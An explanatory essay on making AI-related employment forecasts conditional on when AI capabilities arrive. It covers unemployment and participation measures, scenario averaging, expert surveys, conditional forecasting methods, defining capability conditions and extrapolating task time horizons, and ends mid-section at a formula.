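# Making employment forecasts conditional on when AI capabilities arrive

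## Why a jobs forecast needs a date for AI capabilities

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment differ widely, in part because forecasters have different AI systems in mind and expect them at different times. Even a single model can produce very different projections for the United States in 2030, as shown by the one that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) developed at the research institute of the AI company Anthropic and described in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In one projection, AI raises the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point. In another, the rate reaches nearly 12 percent (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*), about three times its level in November 2026.

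Both projections use the same equations with different inputs. In the mild projection, AI can do or help with a fifth of the economy's tasks by 2030, and people use it for a fifth of those, or 4 percent of all work. In the severe projection, AI can do or help with half of all tasks by 2030, and people use it for 60 percent of those, or 30 percent of all work. AI also replaces workers more often than it assists them in the severe projection, and laid-off office workers find it harder to change occupations. Korinek and colleagues don't call either projection a prediction or say how likely it is.

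In every version, the authors assume that AI's reach grows toward all cognitive work, which they estimate is about 62 percent of all work. The versions differ in how far AI has progressed by 2030. The authors stop there, but extending the mild projection's curve suggests that AI would not reach half of all tasks until around 2045. So a claim like "AI that can do half of all work will cause mass unemployment" is incomplete without a year.

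A *capability condition* is a statement of what AI systems can do, at what cost and how reliably. Its *arrival date* is the date AI first meets the condition, and a person's *timeline* is the probabilities they assign to possible arrival dates. A *scenario* is a description of a possible future. A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of an outcome given that a condition holds, such as unemployment in 2030 if AI can do a specified set of office tasks by 2028.

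### What the employment measures count

A forecast needs to define its outcome as carefully as its condition. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. In the United States, the rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* sets out the rules. To count as unemployed, a person must have no job and be available to start one. They must also have actively looked for work in the previous four weeks, unless they are awaiting recall from a temporary layoff. Sending out applications counts as actively looking but attending a training course does not, so a laid-off paralegal who stops applying for jobs is no longer counted as unemployed, whether they have enrolled in a nursing program or given up. Any paid work during the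 survey week makes a person employed, so the paralegal would also stop counting as unemployed if they drove deliveries for six hours a week.

Exits of this kind can be large enough to lower the unemployment rate even while employment falls. Over the year to November 2026, the US unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000, while the adult population grew by more than a million. The rate fell because the labor force shrank by about a million people. Economists call this a fall for the wrong reason, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). If the same share of adults had been in the labor force as a year earlier, with no additional jobs, the rate would have been about 5 percent. These figures don't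 show that AI caused the exits, since people also leave the labor force to retire, study or look after relatives. But if an AI shock pushed people out in the same way, it would be hard to see in the unemployment rate.

The labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, does fall when people leave the labor force. For that reason, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, made it their main labor-market measure in a survey of economists, AI specialists, proven forecasters and the general public. When economists assumed very rapid rather than slow AI progress by 2030, their forecasts for that year changed more for participation than for unemployment. The median participation forecast fell by 2.2 points, from 61.5 to 59.3 percent, while the median unemployment forecast rose by one point, from 5 to 6 percent.

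The participation rate can also miss job losses, because a worker who loses a job and keeps searching is still in the labor force. A wave of layoffs may therefore not move the rate at all for a while. The rate also drifts for demographic reasons. Even with slow AI progress, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected it to fall to about 59 percent by 2050, so estimating AI's effect requires subtracting that drift first. The employed share of adults (59.3 percent in November 2026) doesn't depend on who is searching for work, though an aging population lowers it too.

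Employment by occupation, a count of the people working in each kind of job, shows movement that both rates can hide. In the middle scenario of the same Anthropic model, AI displaces 2.5 percent of all workers from knowledge occupations by 2030. The chart in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* shows that 1.8 percentage points of these have moved into other kinds of work and 0.7 have yet to move. The unemployment rate would capture roughly the 0.7, while a count by occupation would capture the whole 2.5. But the count doesn't show whether the people who left are earning less, or whether the occupation shrank because employers laid people off or because they left vacancies unfilled. It also doesn't show changes in the work inside the occupation, which are AI's first effect.

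### From what AI can do to what the statistics record

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic uses the example of a nurse. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions. This is *augmentation*, in which a person still does the task, but faster or better. AI may also chart vital signs or order the ward's supplies in her place, which is *automation*. And it creates new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. A job's *exposure* is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. When exposure is high, workers may lose the job or keep it in a changed form, or employers may hire more of them, so a figure such as "40 percent of tasks exposed" is not enough to forecast employment.

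Exposure measures what AI could do, but employment responds to what employers use it for, which can be far less. As Korinek says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), even impressive AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the starting values for mid-2026 are that AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and is used for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. Because the model multiplies the two numbers, different beliefs can produce the same result. AI would account for 10 percent of work if it could do half of all tasks and people used it for a fifth of those, or if it could do a fifth and people used it for half. If a forecaster publishes only the job losses, readers can't tell which of these combinations the forecaster expects. A forecast should therefore state the *adoption lag*,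 the time between a capability's arrival and its widespread use, separately from the arrival date.

Suppose, for example, that in 2028 AI gains the capability to settle routine insurance claims as reliably as a clerk and for less money. Adoption takes another two years, while insurers connect the AI to their records and satisfy their lawyers and regulators. Insurers then need fewer clerks per claim, but cheaper claims handling may win them customers, and somebody has to review the refusals. The net effect is the change in labor demand. In the re-employment stage, some of the clerks who lost their jobs find new ones within weeks, some keep applying for a year, some go back to school and some retire early. The final stage is measured employment, in which the household survey counts the clerks with new jobs as employed, those still applying as unemployed, and the students and early retirees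 as outside the labor force.

Changing only the first date changes the forecast. The unemployment figure for 2030 reflects two years of layoffs if the capability arrives in 2026 and none if it arrives in 2031, even though the forecaster's opinions about insurers and clerks are the same in both cases.

When AI capabilities arrive affects how much disruption they cause, as well as when it happens. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, firms with too many cognitive workers first stop replacing those who quit, and lay people off only if that is not enough. In normal times, about 0.6 percent of these workers quit each month, or about 7 percent a year. At that rate, if demand for them fell by a fifth over ten years, employers could avoid layoffs, though newcomers to the field would find fewer openings. The same fall over two years would lead to layoffs, because too few workers would quit in that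 time. Two forecasters may therefore agree on how much work AI will eventually take over but expect quite different unemployment in the meantime.

### Averaging over scenarios

Nobody knows the arrival date, so a forecaster who wants a single all-things-considered number has to average. This number is the *unconditional forecast*, and the rule for it is short:

unconditional forecast = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × forecast given that scenario)

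The scenarios must not overlap and must together cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to one. Suppose a forecaster, Ana, gives a 30 percent chance that AI will be able to do a named set of office tasks by the end of 2028. She expects unemployment in 2030 to be 9 percent if AI can do them by then and 4.5 percent if it can't. Her unconditional forecast is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 5.85 percent.

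Ana does not expect unemployment near 5.85 percent in either scenario, though the figure is a reasonable summary for someone who must budget for a single number. The rule in this form holds for averages and probabilities, but not for medians, which many surveys report. Combining medians properly requires the forecaster's full probability distribution for each scenario. When Karger and colleagues analyze disagreement, they treat each person's unconditional forecast as a mixture of these distributions, weighted by that person's scenario probabilities.

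### Three kinds of apparent disagreement

Add two more invented forecasters, Ben and Carla, who answer the same questions as Ana.

| Forecaster | Chance that AI can do the tasks by the end of 2028 | 2030 unemployment if it can | 2030 unemployment if it cannot | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 9% | 4.5% | 5.85% |
| Ben | 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 4.95% |
| Carla | 30% | 6% | 4.5% | 4.95% |

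Ana's own 9 percent and 4.5 percent do not conflict, because they rest on different premises. The same would be true if two people had published one each, though headlines that dropped the "if" could make them seem to disagree. Much writing on AI and work has this conditional form. The organizers of a 2025 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, asked economists to begin by assuming AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center". In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek acknowledge significant uncertainty about whether and when such AI will exist. A reader who thinks it is forty years away can accept every conclusion in the volume. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed an open letter stating that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years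 and that this could bring large-scale job displacement, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). This wording is looser still, since someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent could both sign.

Ana and Ben disagree only about when AI capabilities will arrive. They expect the same unemployment in each scenario, so the whole 0.9-point gap between their unconditional forecasts comes from the different probabilities they give to arrival by 2028. This is a *timeline disagreement*. Evidence about the progress of AI systems could close the gap, but a new study of how laid-off clerks fare would not, unless it changed only one person's expectations.

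Ana's and Carla's forecasts also differ by 0.9 points. They give the AI the same chance of arriving but disagree about how the economy will respond, which is a *response disagreement*. Carla may expect insurers to adopt the AI slowly, or displaced clerks to find other work quickly. She may also expect many of those clerks to stop looking for work, in which case her 6 percent is no more optimistic a forecast than Ana's 9 percent, and the two should compare participation rates.

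Ben and Carla publish the same number and would probably think they agree. But if the AI arrives in 2028, Ben's forecast for 2030 becomes 9 percent and Carla's becomes 6 percent.

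## How conditional forecasts are made

Ana, Ben, Carla and their numbers are fictional. A real forecast of unemployment "if AI can do the tasks by 2028" needs a basis for linking the condition to the outcome. A statistical model estimates that link from past data. Many official projections fix one assumption, whether or not anyone expects it to come true, and work out the rest. A survey asks people what they would expect if the condition were met.

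### Conditioning inside a statistical model

The simplest case has two quantities that tend to move together, such as next year's economic growth, X, and next year's unemployment rate, Y. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the two follows a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution with means μX and μY, standard deviations σX and σY, and correlation ρ. If growth turns out to be x, then

mean of Y given x = μY + ρ × (σY / σX) × (x − μX)

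standard deviation of Y given x = σY × √(1 − ρ²)

For example, the forecaster expects growth of 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and unemployment of 4.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between the two is −0.6. If a recession shrinks output by 1 percent, growth is 3 points below its mean. Each point of shortfall adds 0.6 × 1/1.5 = 0.4 points to expected unemployment, so the conditional forecast is 4.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 5.7 percent. Knowing growth also reduces the standard deviation of unemployment from 1 point to 0.8. The average of the conditional forecasts over every possible growth rate, weighted by probability, is the unconditional forecast of 4.5 percent.

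Economists do the same with more variables over many months. A *vector autoregression* is a set of equations that predict each variable from the recent past of all of them. A *shock* is the part of a variable's value that the equations fail to predict. In *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, Waggoner and Zha (1998) fitted a vector autoregression to US data from 1959 to 1980 on six variables, including unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate (the interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers). They then forecast the next four years on the condition that the funds rate followed a particular path.

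The calculation starts with the model's own forecast, assuming no further shocks. The assumed interest rates will differ from that forecast, and future shocks have to make up the difference. The condition is R′ε = r, where ε is the list of future shocks, R holds the effect of each shock on the funds rate and r holds the differences. Many combinations of shocks satisfy it. Forecasters had previously used only the most likely combination, R(R′R)⁻¹r, which gives a single path for unemployment. Waggoner and Zha instead drew thousands of combinations from the full conditional distribution, which has that mean and the variance I − R(R′R)⁻¹R′, where I is the identity matrix. They also varied the model's coefficients, which can't be estimated exactly from 22 years of data. The result is a range of outcomes for each variable.

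A *hard* condition fixes a variable at an exact value, and a *soft* condition allows a range. For a soft condition, forecasters simulate many futures and keep those in which the variable stays within the range. Most statements about AI would be soft conditions. For example, "AI can do at least half of office tasks by 2028" allows any share from half to all.

Waggoner and Zha assumed the funds-rate path that actually occurred, so none of their forecast errors came from a wrong condition. With the coefficients fixed at their best estimates, the forecasts for inflation and unemployment still missed by a wide margin in all four years. Allowing for uncertainty about the coefficients brought most outcomes inside or close to the 68 percent probability bands, but unemployment in 1984 remained outside. Knowing the path of AI capabilities in advance might likewise not be enough to forecast unemployment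 accurately.

Also, a model of this kind can condition only on variables in its data, and no long historical series measures AI capability. A forecaster could instead condition on something AI is supposed to raise, such as economic growth. But Karger and colleagues note that the literature on advanced AI includes growth rates of around 30 percent a year, and with growth that high, the formula above puts unemployment at minus 6.7 percent. The standard deviation would still be 0.8 points, the same as for an ordinary recession, because it doesn't depend on how extreme x is.

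A curve that flattened out near zero would avoid predicting negative unemployment, but it would still predict more jobs when growth is fast. Fast growth meant more jobs in the past largely because firms needed more workers to produce more. If AI does the extra work, growth and unemployment could rise together. The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Statistical relationships partly reflect how people have adapted to the policies of their time, so they can stop holding when policy changes and people adapt again. People would also adapt to AI. For instance, students might avoid accounting, and firms might stop hiring trainees before the AI that could replace them arrives.

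### What central banks do with conditions

Central banks routinely publish conditional forecasts, and readers often miss the conditions. The Bank of England's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, that the government will tax and spend as it has announced, and that energy prices will follow the futures markets. The committee that sets interest rates doesn't choose these assumptions and may not believe them. If markets expect a rate of 5 percent and the committee expects to set 4, the published forecast still shows what inflation would be if the rate were 5 percent.

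Bernanke (2024) criticized this arrangement in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. The former Federal Reserve chair reviewed the Bank's methods after it and other central banks had made unusually large forecast errors. He advised the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios beside it. These could compare interest-rate policies, estimate the effect of a risk such as an energy shock, or show what would happen if the committee were wrong about how the economy works. He also suggested rerunning old forecasts with the true values of the assumed variables. Any remaining error would then have to come from the model or the forecasters' judgment. The same test would work for employment forecasts that assume AI capabilities for 2028 or 2030, once the actual capabilities are known.

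Two years later, the Bank of England dropped its central forecast for one report. War in the Middle East had made energy prices highly uncertain, so the April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead, as Taylor (2026) observed in *Central reservations*. According to Reuters (2026), the mildest scenario assumed that oil and gas prices would follow the futures markets and that households would cut their spending by more than past behavior would suggest. Inflation in that scenario peaks at a little over 3.5 percent. A reader who accepts the energy prices but doubts the spending cuts can't tell from that figure alone what inflation to expect. An AI scenario that combined a capability with a guess about how employers will react would have the same problem.

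### Projections under a fixed assumption

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget, assumes in its baseline projections that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. Congress needs a fixed reference point because a bill's cost is estimated as the change it would make to the baseline. Until mid-2025, CBO therefore assumed that many of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals would end that December, as the law required. Congress extended most of them in July. The baseline had correctly described the consequences of existing law, but anyone who read it as a prediction would have expected too much tax revenue.

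CBO's baseline fixes only the laws. Its figures for employment and growth are forecasts of what is likely under those laws, so they can't serve as a "no AI" benchmark. CBO expects a labor force participation rate of about 62 percent in the late 2040s. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expect 58.3 percent in 2050, nearly 4 points less. When the same economists assume slow AI progress, their median is still only 59.2 percent, so about 3 of the 4 points must come from something other than AI, such as different views about aging or immigration.

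Climate researchers apply the method to whole societies. Their *shared socioeconomic pathways* describe five ways the world could develop up to 2100, ranging from a turn toward sustainability to rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Each has its own figures for population, education, urbanization and income. Researchers derive emissions from a pathway and an assumed level of climate policy, and different teams run their climate models on the same emissions. Because the teams share assumptions about society, any difference in their projected warming reflects disagreement about the climate. Labor economists could likewise run their models on a common path for AI capabilities, which would separate disagreement about how employment responds to AI from disagreement about when the capabilities arrive.

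The pathways don't have probabilities assigned to them. Climate researchers had debated whether to assign them after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published an earlier set of emissions scenarios in 2000. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that if the experts who built the scenarios didn't say how likely they were, users would guess for themselves. Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet, and that the probabilities used in natural science don't apply to such choices. The way the pathways were later used supports Schneider's worry. Many studies described the pathway with the highest emissions as "business as usual", and in 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading because such high emissions had become unlikely.

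Scenarios can reasonably omit probabilities when they are used to test a plan, since a flood barrier or an unemployment insurance fund should survive some unlikely futures. But nobody can calculate an unconditional forecast without probabilities. The mild and severe projections from Korinek and colleagues' model have this limitation, and a headline that reports only the severe one can mislead readers in the same way as the phrase "business as usual".

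### Asking people for conditional forecasts

People can give both the probabilities and the conditional forecasts, even for a world for which no data exist. Karger and colleagues ran their survey from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organizations), 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 401 members of the general public. Participants took an average of eight hours to answer the questions. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished the survey.

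The survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, covering research, problem-solving, creative work, the ability to act independently, and robotics. The table gives some of the survey's examples.

| Scenario | Freelance software jobs | Customer service | Household robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person a day | AI can resolve most complaints, as part of a human team | Can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | 38.6% |
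| Moderate | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | AI could replace nearly the whole team | Can load a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | No human freelancer outperforms AI | No human agent outperforms AI | Can do the dishes in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing, faster than most people | 14.0% |

A capability counts only if AI can do the work at least as reliably as human professionals and for no more than a professional's 2025 salary. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely employers would use it. Because progress could be fast in software and slow in robotics, the survey asked which scenario a panel of experts would pick in 2030 as the best overall match.

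The groups gave similar probabilities. Superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 12.6 percent and the public put it at 18.1 percent. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent, and economists gave them 61 percent. Individuals differed more than groups did. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario between 6.7 and 20 percent. Some of the similarity between groups may come from the questionnaire, which told respondents that an earlier expert panel had averaged 29.8, 47.9 and 22.3 percent on a closely related question. The probabilities also date from early in a year of fast progress. By February 2026, respondents to a separate survey were giving the rapid scenario a higher probability, though their economic forecasts were much the same.

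Respondents forecast each outcome for 2030 and 2050 four times, once unconditionally and once for each of three scenarios. Karger and colleagues then checked that each unconditional forecast was between the lowest and highest of the conditional forecasts it averages. They asked experts who had broken this rule to reconsider, and dropped the forecasts that still broke it. Other checks looked for probable typing errors, such as a participation rate outside the range of 25 to 85 percent. A stricter check compared each unconditional forecast with the probability-weighted average of the person's own conditional forecasts, but the tolerance printed in the paper is five times the forecast itself, so no participation forecast could fail.

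The next table shows the forecasts for labor force participation, which was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Each cell gives the group's median, followed in parentheses by the range that covers the middle half of its members' best guesses.

| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% (60.0–62.5) | 59.3% (56.4–61.0) | 58.3% (55.2–60.5) | 55.0% (50.0–60.0) |
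| AI experts | 61.3% (60.0–62.3) | 60.0% (56.9–62.1) | 59.7% (54.9–62.0) | 54.0% (44.1–61.0) |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% (60.0–63.0) | 59.0% (55.5–62.0) | 58.2% (54.0–61.0) | 54.6% (35.9–60.0) |
| General public | 62.0% (61.0–63.0) | 60.2% (56.9–63.0) | 60.0% (58.5–63.0) | 58.0% (50.0–63.0) |

In the slow scenario, the economists' median forecasts of participation were 61.5 percent for 2030 and 59.2 percent for 2050. The survey asked for ranges only in the unconditional and rapid cases. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that participation would be between 45.5 and 61 percent, according to the summary by Karger and colleagues. The top of that range is higher than the median for the slow scenario, so the typical economist allowed for rapid AI progress with no loss of participation. Pooling all the economists' distributions gives wider ranges because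 it includes the disagreement between economists as well as each economist's uncertainty. For 2030, the pooled 80 percent range was 56.9 to 65.2 percent unconditionally and 53.1 to 64.4 percent in the rapid scenario. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, it was 44.8 to 64.7 percent.

Only the rapid scenario raised the economists' median unemployment forecast for 2030, from 5 to 6 percent. For 2050, their median was 5 percent both unconditionally and in the slow scenario, and 6 percent in the other two. AI experts expected 8 percent in 2050 if progress was rapid. The economists' pooled unconditional forecasts had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points for 2030 and 3.2 for 2050, so a stable median didn't mean they were confident. Weighting the three 2050 medians by the economists' average probabilities for the scenarios gives 5.6 percent, compared with their unconditional median of 5 percent.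 This difference doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, because a weighted average of conditional medians need not equal the unconditional median.

The economists' results also depend on how the researchers weighted the sample. Participants were younger and more often European than invited economists overall, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. Without the weights, the median for 2050 in the rapid scenario would be 58 percent instead of 55. The researchers note that this difference is well within the economists' uncertainty, but it is large compared with the 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios.

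Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Those who departed from the written scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Someone who pictures AI barely meeting the description of the rapid scenario will expect less disruption than someone who pictures it far exceeding that description. The researchers think these differences had a limited effect, but they suspect that prominently displaying historical data on the forecasting page kept people's forecasts close to past values.

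### How the survey arrives at 10 million lost jobs

The survey's best-known result is that rapid AI progress would lead to "around 10 million lost jobs" by 2050. Karger and colleagues calculated that number, which no respondent gave, from the economists' median forecasts of labor force participation. The participation rate was 62 percent in February 2026. It falls by 7 points, to 55 percent, in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points, to 59.2 percent, in the slow one. The researchers treat the 2.8-point decline as the effect of aging and other causes unrelated to AI. The remaining 4.2 points are 60 percent of the rapid-scenario decline, which the paper describes as "roughly half". Multiplying 4.2 percent by the current adult population of about 270 million gives roughly 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million because the calculation is imprecise.

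The figure counts only people who have left the labor force, not those who lose a job and keep looking, but the economists' unemployment forecasts allow a rough correction. The employed share of adults would be 56.2 percent in the slow scenario, with 5 percent unemployment, and 51.7 percent in the rapid one, with 6 percent unemployment. The difference is about 12 million workers at today's population, and more if the population grows.

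The slow scenario is also an imperfect stand-in for a world without AI. In that scenario, AI can already do half of day-long software jobs in 2030, and the scenario doesn't specify what happens over the following twenty years. An economist who expected slow progress until 2030 and fast progress afterward would have included the later job losses in the 2050 forecast for the slow scenario, so subtracting that forecast removes those losses from the estimate.

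The 10 million figure applies only if progress is rapid, which the economists considered 14 percent likely. Their unconditional median forecast for 2050 is just 0.9 percentage points below the slow scenario's, or about 2.4 million people by the same arithmetic.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Even a perfectly accurate 10 million figure wouldn't measure AI's effect on employment. As Karger and colleagues acknowledge, worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too. If someone learns that AI advanced quickly up to 2030, they can also infer that chips were available, that investors kept paying for data centers and that no war interrupted the chip supply. All of these affect employment in their own right.

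An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a trade war that restricts the supply of AI chips. The chance of rapid AI progress is 40 percent without the trade war and 10 percent with it. Unemployment starts at 4.5 percent, and the trade war would raise it by 2 percentage points and rapid AI progress by 1.

Suppose unemployment would be 4.5 percent with neither rapid AI nor a trade war, and that rapid AI adds 1 point and a trade war adds 2. If 20 percent of the futures with rapid AI include a trade war, expected unemployment in them is 4.5 + 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.9 percent. If 60 percent of the futures without rapid AI include one, expected unemployment in those is 4.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.7 percent. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but they differ by 0.2 points even though AI raises unemployment by 1 point, because trade wars are less common in the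 futures with rapid AI. With other assumptions, the gap could be larger than AI's effect.

Which number is more useful depends on the decision. A state government estimating how much unemployment insurance it will have to pay if AI advances rapidly should use the 5.9 percent, because it will face everything that comes with rapid progress. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down to protect jobs needs the causal effect of 1 point, since slowing AI wouldn't start a trade war.

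Statistical models have the same difficulty. In *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, Doan, Litterman and Sims (1984) warned that the relationships in models like theirs are not necessarily causal. In the past, interest rates were often high because the Federal Reserve was responding to high inflation. A model estimated on those years may therefore forecast high inflation when high rates are assumed, even though raising rates tends to reduce inflation.

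To find out what an interest rate increase does, an analyst has to condition on a policy shock, meaning a change in rates that isn't a response to the economy. Identifying such shocks requires assumptions about cause and effect that don't come from the data. Waggoner and Zha show that, in a standard model, the choice of assumptions changes a forecast conditioned on the policy shock but not one conditioned on the path of interest rates.

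A survey can ask for a causal estimate directly, for example by asking how unemployment would change if the same AI systems were added to the future a respondent otherwise expects. Karger and colleagues did this for six policies, including support for retraining, and told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation. For AI itself, they asked only for conditional forecasts.

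## Defining the capability and estimating its arrival date

Karger and colleagues described their scenarios in detail, but respondents still pictured different AI systems. Many claims about AI and jobs state their condition in only a few words, such as "human-level AI by 2030". If two people forecast unemployment under that condition and disagree in 2030 about whether AI met it, nobody can say whose forecast was better.

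### Repairing a vague condition

"Human-level" doesn't specify which human or what work. A forecaster interested in office jobs can replace it with a list of tasks. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database describes nearly 19,000 tasks by occupation, so the forecast's condition could require testing a system on 500 tasks from the office and administrative occupations. Choosing them at random prevents a developer from picking the tasks its system does best.

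The condition must also specify a success rate, including how good an answer must be and how often the AI must produce one. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to grade answers from 41 AI models to O*NET tasks. The workers considered 60 percent of the answers usable without edits, but judged only 49.7 percent to be at least as good as an average worker's and 27 percent to be better. By mid-2024, the best models gave usable answers 60 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Even a year later, they reached 80 percent only on tasks that take about five minutes or less.

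"Cheaper than a human" should cover the whole cost of getting the work done. Suppose a person checks every AI answer and redoes the bad ones. If a is the cost of the AI's attempt, r the cost of checking, h the cost of a person doing the task and p the chance that the AI's answer is acceptable, then

average cost per task = a + r + (1 − p) × h

The AI saves money only if the cost of its attempt plus the cost of checking it (a + r) is less than its success rate times the cost of having a person do the task (p × h). For example, suppose a person does a task for $40, an AI attempts it for $1, and a person redoes it whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time and checking costs $10, the average cost is $15. If it succeeds 60 percent of the time and checking costs $25, the average cost is $42, and the employer would do better to keep the person.

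The cost of checking depends on how much supervision the AI needs. "AI can settle insurance claims" may be true whether a clerk approves every settlement, audits one in fifty, or checks none, but the insurer needs very different numbers of clerks in each case. The condition should therefore state how much help the AI may get and what share of its work a person reviews. It should also state whether physical work counts, since including it makes the date depend on robotics. Even office jobs include some physical tasks, such as sorting mail, and the tester needs to know whether to exclude these or count them as failures.

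Somebody has to judge the result. Mertens and colleagues didn't tell their graders that the answers came from AI, a good precaution against bias for or against it. AI graders are cheaper but can miss things. *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes projects that business professor Ethan Mollick ran with the model Claude Fable 5.2. The AI critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed fixes, but Mollick had to judge for himself whether the work was too long, repetitive or unappealing.

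Finally, "by 2030" could mean the first or the last day of the year, and "AI can" could refer to an unreleased model in a laboratory or to a product that any firm can buy. Employment mostly responds to the product. With these choices made, the condition might read as follows:

The capability counts as having arrived if, by December 31, 2030, US businesses can buy an AI system that succeeds on at least 95 percent of 500 tasks drawn at random from O*NET's office and administrative occupations, excluding tasks with physical steps. A task counts as a success if experienced workers who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work judge it at least as good as an average worker's. The system gets the instructions and files that a new employee would get, and no other help. The total cost, including checking and fixing the work, must be at most half the cost of having people do it. A testing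 body named in advance runs the test and publishes the result by March 31, 2031.

The thresholds of 95 percent and one half are arbitrary, and a system that scored 94 percent would affect employment about as much as one that scored 95. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving forecasts for two or three success rates.

### How wording moves the date

A survey that Katja Grace and co-authors conducted in late 2023 and published in 2024 shows how much wording matters. They asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about machines doing every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of machines reaching this level by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

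An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet it was 69 years later. One possible reason is that respondents asked about occupations picture particular people, such as a surgeon, and notice parts of the job that they wouldn't think of when asked about "every task". Some may also have considered adoption despite the instruction not to.

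The survey's two dates, 2047 and 2116, lead to very different labor forecasts. Someone who is 20 in 2026 will be 41 in 2047 and would be 110 in 2116, so forecasters citing the same survey could expect machines to be able to do every job either halfway through that person's career or long after retirement. The dates were also unstable, since the corresponding survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164. Respondents also tended to give later dates when the survey named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year.

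More recent surveys have asked about other capabilities. In one described by EconoTimes, about 40 percent of researchers who actively use AI expected models to conduct entire research projects without human direction by 2030. Models could do that without being able to do every task, so the result doesn't measure how far the 2047 date has moved.

### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

Forecasters can survey opinions about when a capability will arrive, but they can also measure what AI does now and extrapolate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the most widely used measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the average time of the people who completed it. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a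 curve for the agent's chance of success at each length. The agent's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could hand those over entirely.

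From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Progress has since been faster than some close observers expected. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the next leading model reached about 12 hours within weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with a task set that included longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

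A forecaster can turn these numbers into a date with one formula:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time in months)

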